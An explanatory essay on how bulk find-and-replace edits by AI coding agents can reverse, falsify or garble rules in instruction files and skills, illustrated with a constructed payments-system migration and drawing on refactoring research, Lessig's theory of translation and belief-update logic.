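# Why find-and-replace fails on rules whose context has changed

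## Instruction files and bulk edits by AI agents

Suppose a software team switches from `requests`, a Python library for fetching data over the web, to `httpx`, another library that does the same job. The team writes "Use httpx, not requests" in its notes for contributors. A few months later, someone replaces `requests` with `httpx` in every file to remove the old name. The note now reads "Use httpx, not httpx", so it both requires and forbids the same library.

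Laws, contracts and staff handbooks have the same weakness, since they also refer to things by names that change. Replacing an old name with a new one works when only the name has changed. If something else the rule relied on has changed too, the rule may need to be reversed, deleted or given a new meaning. Sometimes the old name should stay, as in the team's note, which was correct before anyone edited it. A human colleague who read "Use httpx, not httpx" would probably guess what had happened, but AI agents now read many of these lines, and they write and edit them in bulk.

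### Coding agents, instruction files and skills

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model. It takes a task in ordinary language, works out the steps, edits files, runs commands and tests, and tries again when something fails, mostly without help. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. A new session starts without the previous conversation, so teams write what they would otherwise have to explain every time in an instruction file, a text file usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in the project's top folder. Anthropic advises in its Claude Code documentation adding a line when the model makes the same mistake a second time, or when a new teammate would need the same information.

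When a session starts, Claude Code collects the instruction files in the folder where it is running and in every folder above it, joins them into a single text and passes this to the model ahead of the user's task. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a similar process for Codex, which reads the files before doing anything else, joins them from the top of the project downwards, and by default stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB, roughly five thousand words. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists CLAUDE.md and Google's GEMINI.md, both meant for competing products, among the formats Copilot's agent supports. One edited line can therefore reach every later session in several products. But the model might not follow that line, as Anthropic describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration".

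Instruction files for AI agents are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found them in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active code repositories on GitHub, and in 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest hand-sorted survey of what instruction files contain. It collects 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories where agents were already in use, and classifies the contents of 332 Claude Code files by hand. Of these 332 files, 75.9% covered test procedures, 70.8% gave details of how to write the code and 68.1% described the system's architecture, while only 14.8% covered security. Most of this content describes how one project currently works, which is the kind of information that goes out of date.

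Agents read instruction files and also write some of them. In Zarzycki's census, 24.5% of the 106,279 commits (saved sets of changes) that touched instruction files carried the signature of an AI tool. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no signature. The signature also doesn't show which words the agent wrote. Many projects encourage agents to edit these files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce one file with an instruction for agents to update it whenever they learn something that future tasks might need.

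Longer procedures usually go into skills. A skill is a reusable written procedure that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes the usual contents of a skill's folder as a core file, SKILL.md, which sets out the workflow, and optional scripts, reference documents and configuration files. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 138,133 public SKILL.md files, with a median length of 687 words.

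A skill, unlike an instruction file, loads in stages. At startup the agent sees only its name and a short description. It reads the body when a task seems to match, and opens the supporting files if it needs them. An error in the body can therefore have no effect for months, until a matching task comes along. An error in the description may keep the agent from ever opening the skill. Zhang and colleagues ran a simple keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills, and it ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when the description was sound and 82.6% when it was defective. Real agents choose with a language model, so the gap for them could be larger or smaller.

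### Commands, and descriptions worded as commands

"Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, just like "Run the tests before you commit." But *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) points out that a line like the one about `print()` records how the code looked when the line was written. The project's programs reported their progress with Python's `print` function, and whoever wrote the line wanted new code to match.

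Only the description can be wrong about the code. A person or an agent can open the existing files and see whether they use `print`. If they all use `logging`, Python's standard module for recording messages, the line no longer describes the project. Reading the code can't show that "run the tests before you commit" is false, because that line makes no claim about the code. People can still check whether it is obeyed, or argue that it wastes time.

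In practice the two are harder to separate than these examples suggest. "Use httpx, not requests" may describe a finished migration. It may also be an order the team issued on the first day of the migration, when every file still used `requests`. In that case the rule and the code disagree, and the rule is right. An agent can find the mismatch by reading the code, but deciding whether to change the rule or the code takes some knowledge of what the team wanted.

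Written reasons would supply that knowledge, but Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives give none, and that only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of theirs. It is also unclear how many apparent commands are really descriptions. Zarzycki used language models to classify the statements, and in the average repository they labeled 52.6% as rules, 29.8% as descriptions and 17.6% as references, such as pointers to other documents. But the line about `print` is worded as binding, so it would presumably count as a rule. When Zarzycki coded 60 statements himself, he agreed with the models on rule versus description a little over 80% of the time.

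### Bulk replacement and rename refactoring

Bulk replacement changes every occurrence of a string of characters across many files, regardless of what each sentence means. Replacing `requests` with `httpx`, for example, also turns "pull requests", the usual term for proposed changes to a project, into "pull httpx". Anthropic suggests that a user might want Claude to remember the preference "always use pnpm, not npm". (Both are programs for installing JavaScript libraries.) Because `pnpm` contains `npm`, replacing `npm` with `pnpm` in that sentence produces "always use ppnpm, not pnpm", which misspells the name of the program the team chose and then prohibits that program.

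Rename refactoring is more selective than find-and-replace. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and a rename refactoring changes a name only where it refers to the same thing. The tool that does this is usually part of the programmer's editor and uses the structure of the program to identify those places. If two functions each have a variable called `total`, it can rename one and leave the other alone.

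Knowing what a name refers to does not settle whether it should change. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Apache Flink, a data-processing system, in which a developer renamed the concept "JoinHint" to "QueryHint". A search for the old name led to 585 locations in 50 files. The developer changed 24 named elements, which required 280 updates in 39 files. Bulk replacement would also have renamed public methods such as `getAllJoinHints`, which the developer left unchanged, presumably because other people's programs call them by that name.

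*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 14,998 commits that agents made to Java projects and found that the agents had set out to refactor in 26.1% of them. Renaming a variable was the most frequent single operation. Bellur and colleagues observe that agents explore a project largely by textual similarity, and so tend to carry a rename further than the developer intended. Agents can also rename too little. When the researchers asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to repeat the Flink change, it renamed only 6 of the 24 elements. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so the figure is a poor guide to present agents. There seems to be no comparable measurement for renames in prose.

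In code, much of the damage shows at once. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, stops with an error when a name refers to nothing. When Bellur and colleagues gave renaming tasks to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, between 45% and 92% of the files it modified failed to compile, depending on the project. That failure rate is high, but nobody would have released those files without noticing. Tests, which run parts of a program and compare the results with what was expected, catch some of the errors that a compiler misses.

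A find-and-replace can leave the rule "Use httpx, not httpx" in an instruction file without causing an error. The sentence is grammatical, the file loads normally, and the next session begins as usual. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) notes that instruction files have no schema (a formal definition of what a valid file may contain) and no built-in confirmation that the agent has followed the rules, so a missed instruction may escape notice. Claude Code now has a useful audit command, with which the model checks a project's instruction files for contradictions and for references to files or commands that do not exist. However, somebody has to run the command, and its results depend on how the model reads the text, whereas a compiler runs the same check every time.

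### Context, background facts and stale rules

Whether a replacement is safe depends on what else has changed along with the name. A rule's context is the state of the world, the code or the organisation in which someone applies it. If a note on a kitchen door reads "Bins out on Tuesday night", its context is one household on one street, with that street's refuse collection. A background fact is something about the context that the rule depends on, whether or not the wording mentions it. The note depends on the lorry coming on Wednesday morning. A stale rule is one that fitted its context when its author wrote it but no longer does. If the council moves the collection to Friday, the note becomes stale even though its wording hasn't changed.

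Searching for a name would not find the problem, because the note mentions neither the lorry nor the council. Software projects have the same difficulty. Xu and Wu report that an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository still contained an instruction for agents to update a document 24 days after someone had deleted that document.

Their example from Supabase, a company that makes a database platform, is closer to the case of the two libraries. Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For 13 days afterwards, agents could still read in a skill file that the dashboard used React 18 and that they should skip React 19 patterns. The maintainers then corrected the file to match the code. If they had only replaced "React 18" with "React 19", the version would have been correct, but agents would still have read the advice to skip React 19 patterns. That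 advice depended on the dashboard using React 18, so once the version changed, somebody had to delete or reverse it.

A stale line in an instruction file also carries more weight than the same line in ordinary documentation. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. Messages from the system's maker and the user rank above text that a tool returns, such as a web page, so that a stranger cannot take over an agent by hiding orders in something it reads. Claude Code and Codex deliver instruction files inside a user message, while the project's code arrives as tool output, so an agent may follow a stale rule over the code that contradicts it. Models do not always follow the hierarchy, however. McMillan cites experiments in which they responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal ranking.

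## What find-and-replace does to a set of rules

Take a constructed example. A company keeps its payments in a system called Atlas. It is building a replacement, Beacon, and plans to switch in March 2025. Ahead of the switch, the team gives its AI agents six rules:

1. Write new payments to Atlas.
2. Never write to Beacon, which is in testing.
3. Atlas, not Beacon, is the authoritative record.
4. Payments before March 2025 are in Atlas.
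5. Ask a person to approve any payment to Atlas above 500.
6. Retry Atlas calls three times, because Atlas drops connections.

After the switch, Beacon is live, and its record is treated as correct wherever the two systems disagree. Atlas keeps the old payments but is now read-only, so programs can look things up in it but can't add anything. The systems also differ in two ways that nobody wrote down. Atlas took amounts in dollars and Beacon takes them in cents, so "500" meant 500 dollars in Atlas but means 5 dollars in Beacon. Beacon also doesn't drop connections, unlike Atlas.

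Someone now asks a coding agent to bring the rules up to date, and the agent replaces "Atlas" with "Beacon" throughout.

### Search, match, substitute, check

The agent begins by searching for "Atlas". According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's search tool returns only the paths of matching files by default. If the agent sets the tool to return the matching lines, it gets five of the six rules. The sixth, the ban on writing to Beacon, doesn't contain the word "Atlas", so the agent can edit the file without ever seeing that rule. Claude Code requires older models to read a file before changing it, but running `grep` on that one file, which prints only the matching lines, counts as reading it. Newer models can often edit a file without reading it first.

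Find-and-replace compares characters. Claude Code's editing tool looks for one exact string, and a single extra space makes it miss. Replacing `Atlas` would therefore leave a setting called `ATLAS_URL` unchanged. Names that are also ordinary words match too much. In *Detecting Fragile Comments*, Ratol and Robillard describe a Java project with a component named `Check`. Renaming it `Rule` by text replacement would also alter every comment that starts "Check whether...". When they used the Eclipse editor's replacement feature to rename a variable called `it` in another project, they counted 244 false matches, some of them in copyright notices.

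If the string being replaced occurs several times in a file, Claude Code's editing tool rejects the edit unless the model either quotes enough surrounding text to single out one occurrence or turns on an option called `replace_all`. Quoting the surrounding text at least puts each sentence in front of the model. For a large number of files, an agent is more likely to run a command such as `sed`, which makes the same substitution in every file on a list.

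Finally the agent searches for "Atlas" again and finds nothing. Once a program has replaced every "Atlas" in a file with a word that doesn't contain "Atlas", a search of that file can't find one. The second search is still worth running because it can turn up files that the replacement missed, but it doesn't cover every file. Claude Code's search skips files that git, the project's version-control program, is set to ignore, so both searches might miss a developer's private notes. Earlier versions also reported "No files found" when the search program had rejected the pattern as invalid without searching any files. Anthropic has since fixed that.

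### The six rules afterwards

| | After replacing "Atlas" with "Beacon" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write new payments to Beacon. | Correct |
| 2 | Never write to Beacon, which is in testing. | Unchanged. Contradicts rule 1, and Beacon is no longer in testing |
| 3 | Beacon, not Beacon, is the authoritative record. | Contradicts itself |
| 4 | Payments before March 2025 are in Beacon. | False, since they are in Atlas |
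| 5 | Ask a person to approve any payment to Beacon above 500. | Requires approval for anything above five dollars |
| 6 | Retry Beacon calls three times, because Beacon drops connections. | Gives a false reason for retries that Beacon doesn't need |

Only the first rule comes out right, and the search for "Atlas" reports no problem with any of them.

Some of the five errors are easier to find than others. Anyone who reads the line "Beacon, not Beacon" can see that it is wrong. Noticing the clash between "write new payments to Beacon" and "never write to Beacon" requires reading both lines together, and they might be a hundred lines apart in a real instruction file. A model may well catch both errors, but not necessarily every time. The last three are harder to find because each is a grammatical, plausible sentence that conflicts with nothing else in the file. A reader would need to know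 something about Beacon to see that it is wrong.

The team also can't undo the replacement by running it backwards. Replacing "Beacon" with "Atlas" would give "Never write to Atlas" and "Atlas, not Atlas", because the file has no record of which "Beacon" used to be "Atlas". The team would have to restore an earlier version.

The trouble seems to come from merging two names into one, so an obvious improvement is to swap them. This takes three replacements instead of one. The agent changes "Atlas" to a placeholder that occurs nowhere else, then "Beacon" to "Atlas", then the placeholder to "Beacon". Without the placeholder, both names would end up as "Atlas". The swap loses no information, since a second swap would restore the original text.

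Swapping gives a different result from plain replacement in only two of the rules, the two that mentioned Beacon to begin with:

- Rule 2 becomes "Never write to Atlas, which is in testing."
- Rule 3 becomes "Beacon, not Atlas, is the authoritative record."

The statement about the authoritative record is now correct, and so is the ban, because Atlas is read-only. But the reason given for the ban is false, because Atlas is an old system being retired and nobody is testing it. The other three faulty rules mention only Atlas, so the swap changes them exactly as the replacement did. Agents following them still go to Beacon for the old payments, ask for approval above five dollars, and attribute dropped connections to Beacon.

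The swapped rules are clearly better than the replaced ones, but a search for "Atlas" finds two lines in them, both of which should name Atlas. Someone who treated an empty search as proof of success would reject the swapped version and keep the one that says "Beacon, not Beacon". A completely correct set of rules would also fail this test, because it has to say somewhere that the old payments are in Atlas.

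### Contrasts, history, units and reasons

Replacing one name with the other destroys any contrast between them, as it did in "Use httpx, not httpx". Contrasts are especially common around a migration, which is when people run bulk replacements. They can stretch over several sentences, like the order to write to Atlas and the ban on writing to Beacon. Swapping the names preserves a contrast but always reverses it. That was right for the authoritative record, because the two systems had changed places, but it would be wrong for "Atlas, not Beacon, holds the payments from 2024".

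Find-and-replace makes historical statements false because they are still about the old system. Where the company stored a payment in 2024 doesn't depend on what it uses now. An agent that relied on the altered rule about old payments would search Beacon, find nothing, and perhaps report that the payment had never been made. A date in the sentence is a useful warning sign, but many historical statements don't have one. For example, "We chose Atlas because the auditors already knew it" has no date, and replacing "Atlas" with "Beacon" would turn it into a false account of why the company chose Beacon.

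The replacement leaves "above 500" unchanged, but the amounts are now in cents, so the limit has dropped from 500 dollars to 5. The team didn't write "dollars" because the unit was obvious with Atlas. This mistake only causes extra approval requests, and the company would probably notice it within a day, when people were asked to approve payments for lunch. If the units had changed from cents to dollars instead, a limit of 50,000 would have risen from 500 dollars to 50,000 dollars, and payments that needed a person's approval would have gone through without anyone hearing about it.

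Reasons are the most misleading of the four. The team had observed that Atlas drops connections. Find-and-replace produces "because Beacon drops connections", which looks like an observation too, though nobody made it, and the engineers who run Beacon might spend an afternoon looking for the fault. But a careful reader can check a false reason, and someone who finds that Beacon's connections are stable has grounds to question the retries. The approval limit has no reason or unit attached, so a reader has nothing to check.

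### An agent renames its own repository

The Atlas rules are invented, and detailed accounts of real bulk replacements are scarce. *Surviving a Repo Rename at Scale* (Bob, 2026) is one such account. Bob, an autonomous AI agent, describes how in February 2026 it renamed `gptme-bob`, the repository that holds its scripts and notes, to `bob`.

A first pass on 27 February updated the settings that would have stopped something from running if left unchanged. The documentation kept the old name for another two days. GitHub redirects a repository's old address to its new one, so most of the outdated links still worked and the rename looked finished. On 1 March, Bob searched for the old name and found it throughout the project. About 80 of the occurrences were folder paths in scripts, about 70 were GitHub addresses, and most of the rest were other paths. Bob made 194 replacements in 84 files with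 a series of `sed` commands. The searching and planning took about ten minutes, and the editing took about fifteen.

The commands Bob published are more careful than the bare replacement in the Atlas example because they look for longer strings such as `/home/bob/gptme-bob`, which are almost certainly paths. They still broke one link. The project contained `check-gptme-bob-issues.md`, a pointer to a file in a separate repository, and Bob couldn't rename it. The replacement changed a reference to this pointer into `check-bob-issues.md`, a file that did not exist. Bob put the old name back by hand.

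Bob proposes an automatic check before every commit because he worries that people will reintroduce the old name by copying lines from old documents. The check searches all the Markdown, shell and Python files for `gptme-bob` and blocks the commit if it finds a match. This makes sense for folder paths, since a path containing the old name is almost certainly broken.

The check would also block correct text. The file reference that Bob restored contains the old name, so if it sits in one of those three kinds of file, the check would block every commit until somebody made an exception. A line such as "This repository was called gptme-bob until February 2026" would have the same effect, although it is permanently true. Published documentation has many sentences like this. The migration guide for Valkey, a database that continues the open-source version of an older one, Redis, describes Valkey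 as "compatible with Redis OSS 7.2". Someone moving from Redis needs to know that, and the sentence has to name Redis to tell them.

A reversed rule passes the check for the opposite reason, because the old name is gone. A check like this for "Atlas" at the payments company would accept "Never write to Beacon" and "Beacon, not Beacon". It would report an error only if someone restored the correct sentence about the old payments.

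Bob's experience is good evidence that find-and-replace suits a plain rename. The repository kept the same contents and purpose, so nearly everything people had written about it under the old name remained true under the new one. The experience offers no evidence about cases where one system takes over from another. Bob mentions no rule that had to be reversed and no limit or reason that depended on the old name. Bob counted broken links but did not report rereading the edited sentences to check whether they were still true.

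### How CoRenameAgent works out the scope of a rename

Researchers have built tools to infer how far a developer meant a rename to go. *CoRenameAgent* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) presents one that runs inside IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used editor for Java programs.

The developer renames one thing by hand, and a language model uses that change to infer what the researchers call a Declared Scope, which has two parts. The pattern gives the old and new wording, such as "join" to "query". The guard, which starts empty, is a condition in ordinary language that limits where the pattern applies. The tool finds other names in the current file that fit the pattern and shows each one to the developer, who accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model rewrites the guard to exclude similar cases, and the developer can edit the new guard.

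In the researchers' main example, a developer renames a field from `duration` to `durationMillis` to make clear that it holds milliseconds. The tool then suggests the same change for another variable called `duration`, but that one holds seconds. The developer rejects the suggestion, and the new guard limits the rename to values in milliseconds. If the developer had accepted it, the program would have run as before, but the variable's name would have given the wrong unit.

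After finishing the first file, the tool looks for others. It traces which parts of the program exchange data with the things already renamed, and it searches nearby folders for the old names. A model then discards the files that don't seem relevant. The cycle repeats up to three times.

The model passes each accepted change to the editor's rename refactoring instead of editing the source code itself. The refactoring blocks any change that would break the program. In Bellur and colleagues' tests, none of these edits caused a compilation error.

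Choosing the right names was harder. The researchers tested the tool, CoRenameAgent, on 318 groups of renames that developers had made. On the newer of two collections, CoRenameAgent, using OpenAI's o4-mini model, found 53% of the developers' renames (its recall), and 45% of the renames it made matched theirs (its precision). Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, found 73% of the developers' renames, but only 28% of the renames it made matched theirs. The comparison favours CoRenameAgent somewhat, because only CoRenameAgent had a simulated developer, a program that knew the correct answers and accepted or rejected each suggestion. Both models were also small, and agents in late 2026 would probably do better.

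A second experiment, on 79 groups of renames, is more informative because the researchers used the same model throughout and added one part of the tool at a time.

| Setup | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, looking at one file | 46% | 17% |
| With a search across the project | 11% | 64% |
| With the developer accepting or rejecting each suggestion | 20% | 63% |
| With the guard rewritten after rejections | 47% | 56% |

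When the model had access to more than one file, it found nearly four times as many of the right names, but about nine in ten of its suggestions were wrong. Rejecting the bad suggestions one by one helped only a little, since the model made similar mistakes elsewhere. Precision recovered when the tool turned each rejection into a written condition and applied it to all later suggestions, although an overly strict condition excluded a few correct renames.

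OpenCode, an open-source coding agent also in the comparison, shows what can happen without such a condition. It was supposed to carry a rename through a project, but it wrote a script that changed "doc" to "document" everywhere, making more than 3,700 unnecessary renames.

The results look better in two smaller studies. When the researchers repeated ten renames from Apache Flink, a data-processing system, CoRenameAgent reproduced 168 of the developers' 185 changes with 71% precision, while Claude Code reproduced 55 with 33% precision. When 20 graduate students used CoRenameAgent on their own projects for a week, they accepted 91% of its suggestions, about twice its precision on the large benchmark. Perhaps the students' projects were simpler. People also probably accept a reasonable new name, whereas on the benchmark it counts as an error if the original developers kept the old one.

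### Why prose rules lack these links

CoRenameAgent can leave the editing to IntelliJ because a program's structure links each name to the thing it refers to. Claude Code also has a tool that follows these links, but it stays inactive until the user installs a plugin for the program's language.

Those links exist only in code. JetBrains' *Rename refactorings*, the manual page for IntelliJ's feature, lists comments and other plain text as options separate from the normal rename. PhpStorm, JetBrains' editor for PHP, has a checkbox that extends a rename to documentation. When a developer ticks it, the editor uses find-and-replace there, because without links it can only match text. CoRenameAgent does the same with comments, except that a model decides which ones to change. The researchers scored only the names in the code, so it isn't known how often the tool handled comments correctly.

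A tool can try to guess which part of a program a phrase refers to. Ratol and Robillard count a phrase as a reference if an informed developer can tell that it is deliberate and specific. They accept that this takes human judgement, which software can only approximate. Their own tool uses clues such as a comment's position and whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the names of methods (a Java program's functions), at least 95% of the mentions it reported were real in five of the six projects they tested. But the tool relies heavily on position, since a comment directly above a method is usually about that method. A line in an instruction file lacks that clue because it isn't next to anything it describes.

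Ratol and Robillard also give an example close to a reversed rule. A method called `setIgnoreInlineTags` has a comment that reads "sets whether inline tags must be ignored". If a developer reverses the setting, so that "true" means the program uses the tags, and renames the method `setUseInlineTags`, the comment will be the opposite of what the code does. A search for the old name wouldn't find the comment, because it is written in ordinary words and doesn't contain the method's name.

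Perfect links would not have fixed the payments rules. The word "Atlas" occurs six times in them and always means the same system, so a tool that could identify exactly what each word referred to would find the same six places as a plain text search. Rename refactoring is designed for one thing that gets a new name, but Atlas and Beacon are two separate systems, each with its own properties. Someone has to check whether each rule about Atlas also holds for Beacon.

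A guard such as "Leave the name alone in statements about payments before March 2025" would protect the rule about old payments. But a guard can only allow or prevent a name change, and the approval limit is wrong under either name because its number has to change.

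## When to keep, rename, reinterpret, reverse or delete a rule

A guard can stop a name change, but the payments team also has to decide what to do with each rule that a name change would spoil. The team can keep the rule, replace the system's name in it, or delete it. It can also reinterpret the rule by changing its terms, limits or units so that it still serves its purpose, or reverse it so that it requires what it used to forbid, or vice versa. The choice depends on which of the rule's background facts are still true.

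### The background-fact test

Take a rule and list the background facts it depends on. Call the list F, and call any one fact on it f. Write f[old → new] for the same fact after the name change. If f is "Atlas accepts new payments", for instance, then f[Atlas → Beacon] is "Beacon accepts new payments". Finally, call the context after the change C. Renaming is enough if both of these conditions hold:

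1. For every f in F, f[old → new] is true in C.
2. C contains no new fact, g, that would have led the author to write a different rule.

The test applies the replacement to the facts behind the rule and checks whether the results are true. The condition about new facts covers things that had no counterpart in the old system. Suppose Beacon has a practice mode in which payments go nowhere. Atlas had no such mode, so nobody would have listed it among the facts behind the rule, but "Write new payments to Beacon" now needs the words "in live mode".

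If a renamed fact turns out to be false, the reason usually points to the right treatment:

- Keep the rule if it is about the old thing and the original fact is still true.
- Reverse it if the two things have changed places.
- Reinterpret it if its purpose still matters but a number, unit or term no longer fits.
- Delete it if the problem it dealt with has gone.

The six payments rules need all five treatments between them.

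| Rule | Background fact | After changing "Atlas" to "Beacon" | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where to write payments | Atlas is live and accepts new payments | True | Rename: "Write new payments to Beacon." |
| 2. Ban on writing to Beacon | Beacon is in testing | Same words, now false | Reverse: "Never write to Atlas, which is read-only." |
| 3. Authoritative record | Atlas's record overrides Beacon's | "Beacon's record overrides Beacon's", which is impossible | Reverse: "Beacon, not Atlas, is the authoritative record." |
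| 4. Old payments | The company stored its payments in Atlas until March 2025 | False, but the original is still true | Keep |
| 5. Approval limit | Atlas takes amounts in dollars | False, since Beacon takes cents | Reinterpret: "Ask a person to approve any payment to Beacon above 50,000 cents." |
| 6. Retries | Atlas drops connections | False | Delete |

The test has to cover every rule in the file, including rules that a search for "Atlas" would miss, such as the ban on writing to Beacon. Reversing that ban is useful because it creates a new ban on writing to Atlas. Lifting it would only repeat the order to write to Beacon.

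The approval limit needs a new number and a new name. Including "cents" in the name helps because the next person to change the system will see which unit the limit is in.

Deleting the retry rule is less certain than the table suggests, because the choice depends on what the rule was for, not just on the facts about the two systems. Atlas presumably still drops connections, and agents still look up old payments there. If the team wrote the rule to get new payments through, they can delete it. If the lookups need retries too, the team should keep the rule under its old name.

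Renaming isn't enough if even one fact a rule depends on has become false, but checking facts can't prove that renaming is enough, because nobody can list everything a rule depends on. Artificial intelligence researchers have discussed a similar difficulty since the 1970s, called the qualification problem, which is that nobody can write down every condition that must hold for an action to have its normal effect. In practice, it is probably quicker to start with the differences between the two systems. Beacon is live, takes cents, holds nothing from before March 2025 and doesn't drop connections. Someone can check every rule against this short list.

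### A setting that changes from "disable" to "enable"

Sometimes the new name means the opposite of the old one. Suppose a project uses a library with a setting called `disable_cache`. (A cache keeps copies of recent results so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again.) A new version of the library replaces that setting with `enable_cache`. Every use of the old setting relied on the rule "`disable_cache = true` turns the cache off". Changing only the name gives "`enable_cache = true` turns the cache off", which is false.

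`disable_cache` means `not enable_cache`, so switching from one to the other requires inverting every value and condition as well as changing the name.

| Before | After replacing "disable" with "enable" | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| `disable_cache = true` | `enable_cache = true` | `enable_cache = false` |
| `if disable_cache:` | `if enable_cache:` | `if not enable_cache:` |
| `if not disable_cache:` | `if not enable_cache:` | `if enable_cache:` |
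| "Set `disable_cache` to true in tests." | "Set `enable_cache` to true in tests." | "Set `enable_cache` to false in tests." |

The instruction about tests still requires the cache to be off, so this counts as reinterpretation even though the value is now the opposite of what it was.

The change can also affect a project that never mentions the setting, where a search for the old name would find nothing to fix. If both versions of the library treat a missing setting as false, upgrading switches the project's cache from on to off.

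If the setting belongs to the project rather than a library, bulk replacement changes both the code that sets it and the code that reads it, so the program runs exactly as before and passes its tests. But `enable_cache = true` now turns the cache off, and the next person who wants the cache on will probably set the wrong value.

### Lessig on translating a text into a new context

Legal scholars have considered the same problem because constitutions stay in force long after the circumstances in which they were written have gone. In *Fidelity in Translation* (1993), Lawrence Lessig argues that staying faithful to a text's original meaning can require reading the same words differently. One example in the essay, which is abridged in the American Constitution Society's *It Is a Constitution We Are Expounding* (2009), is the sentence "Meet me in Cambridge", which can refer to one city when written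 in England and another when written in Massachusetts. A person in England who means the American city has to add "Mass."

Lessig calls a fact a presupposition if the author relied on it, meaning the author would have chosen other words had the fact been different. This is a good test for what belongs in F. The unit belongs there because the payments team would have written a different number if Atlas had taken cents. The make of server can be left out, since the team would have written the same rule if Atlas had run on another one.

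On this account, a faithful reader first finds out what the text meant in its original context, then looks for an application in the present context that has the same meaning. Originalists hold that a constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. Lessig complains that some of them stop after the first step and apply the original meaning as if the context had not changed.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution shows what difference this makes. It protects people from having to be witnesses against themselves in criminal cases. When it was written, judges and magistrates did the questioning, and modern police forces didn't exist. Questioning later moved to the police station. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court required the police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them, and critics accused the Court of inventing the requirement. Lessig, drawing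 on the work of the legal scholar Yale Kamisar, defends it as a translation, because the same words would have protected people far less if the protection hadn't been extended to police questioning.

A translator has to be inventive to find an equivalent, but Lessig also asks for humility. The translator should make the smallest change that preserves the text's meaning, without trying to improve it. An agent converting the approval limit to cents should therefore write 50,000, even if it calculates that 80,000 would be a better limit.

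A genuine translation should also be reversible. Lessig's example is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and originally relied on people being able to sue officers for trespass. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Supreme Court decided that such lawsuits were no longer a sufficient remedy against state officials, and barred state courts from using illegally obtained evidence. Suppose a state then set up a cheap compensation scheme that prevented more illegal searches than the ban on evidence did. Lessig thinks the Court would have little reason to keep the ban in that state, because the presupposition that had failed would hold again. A software team can make its own edits reversible by recording the reasons for them. If it records that the limit is 50,000 because Beacon takes cents, it will know to change the limit if Beacon switches to dollars.

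The theory gives less help in deciding which changes matter. Lessig accepts that the context has always changed in some way, and that perhaps only a few changes call for a translation. Someone who dislikes a rule could look for a changed fact to justify rewriting it.

### Revising a belief and updating it

The background-fact test requires knowing what has changed. Often an agent knows only that a line in a file is false, not whether it was ever true.

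The computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish revision, when someone gets new information about a world that has stayed the same, from update, when the world has changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), they argue that the two need different reasoning.

*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) sets out their best-known example in full. Someone looks into a dim room and sees that exactly one item, a book or a magazine, is on the table, but can't tell which. The person then learns that the book is not on the table. What they can conclude about the magazine depends on how that came about.

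| What might have been on the table | Revision: a closer look shows that the book isn't there | Update: a robot removes the book if it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book | Ruled out | The table is now empty |
| Only the magazine | The magazine is on the table | The magazine is on the table |
| Conclusion | The magazine is on the table | The magazine may or may not be on the table |

Revision discards the possibilities that conflict with the new information, while update keeps them all and applies the change to each. Anyone who used revision after the robot's visit would be sure the magazine was on the table, even though it might have been on the floor the whole time.

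For the payments rules, the distinction determines what happens to statements about the past. Suppose an agent finds that new payments go to Beacon, although the file names Atlas. If the company changed systems in March 2025, the line "Payments before March 2025 are in Atlas" is still true, and the agent should leave it alone. If payments had always gone to Beacon and somebody had typed the wrong name, the line was never true and needs correcting too. In that case bulk replacement would be reasonable, since every statement about "Atlas" would have been about Beacon.

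New evidence doesn't always show which case applies. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of someone who believes that a bird called Tweety has a broken wing, then learns that it doesn't. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken. Such cases are easier to tell apart in software projects, because version history usually records the date of each change to the code and the rules.

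In *Belief Update Revisited* (2007), Lang objects that dividing cases by whether the world is fixed or changing is too simple. Suppose either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and then Bob walks out. Anyone watching would conclude that the office is now empty. Update can't produce that conclusion, even though the world has changed, because it never rules out any of the starting possibilities. Lang argues that update fits an action whose result nobody observes, such as ordering a robot to make something true.

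Ordinary reasoning often needs both methods. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) describes a warehouse agent that expects late deliveries because the forecast was for snow. When a truck arrives on time, the agent should record the arrival, but it should also reconsider whether it snowed at all, since that affects when the other trucks will come. Similarly, if an agent finds that the approval limit is stale because it assumes dollars, other limits in the file may assume dollars too.

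Friedman and Halpern argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that revision works in a changing world as long as the statements themselves can't change from true to false. Replacing Atlas, for example, would make "Atlas is the live system" false but leave "Atlas was the live system in 2024" true. Putting dates in statements therefore makes it much easier to see which ones to keep.

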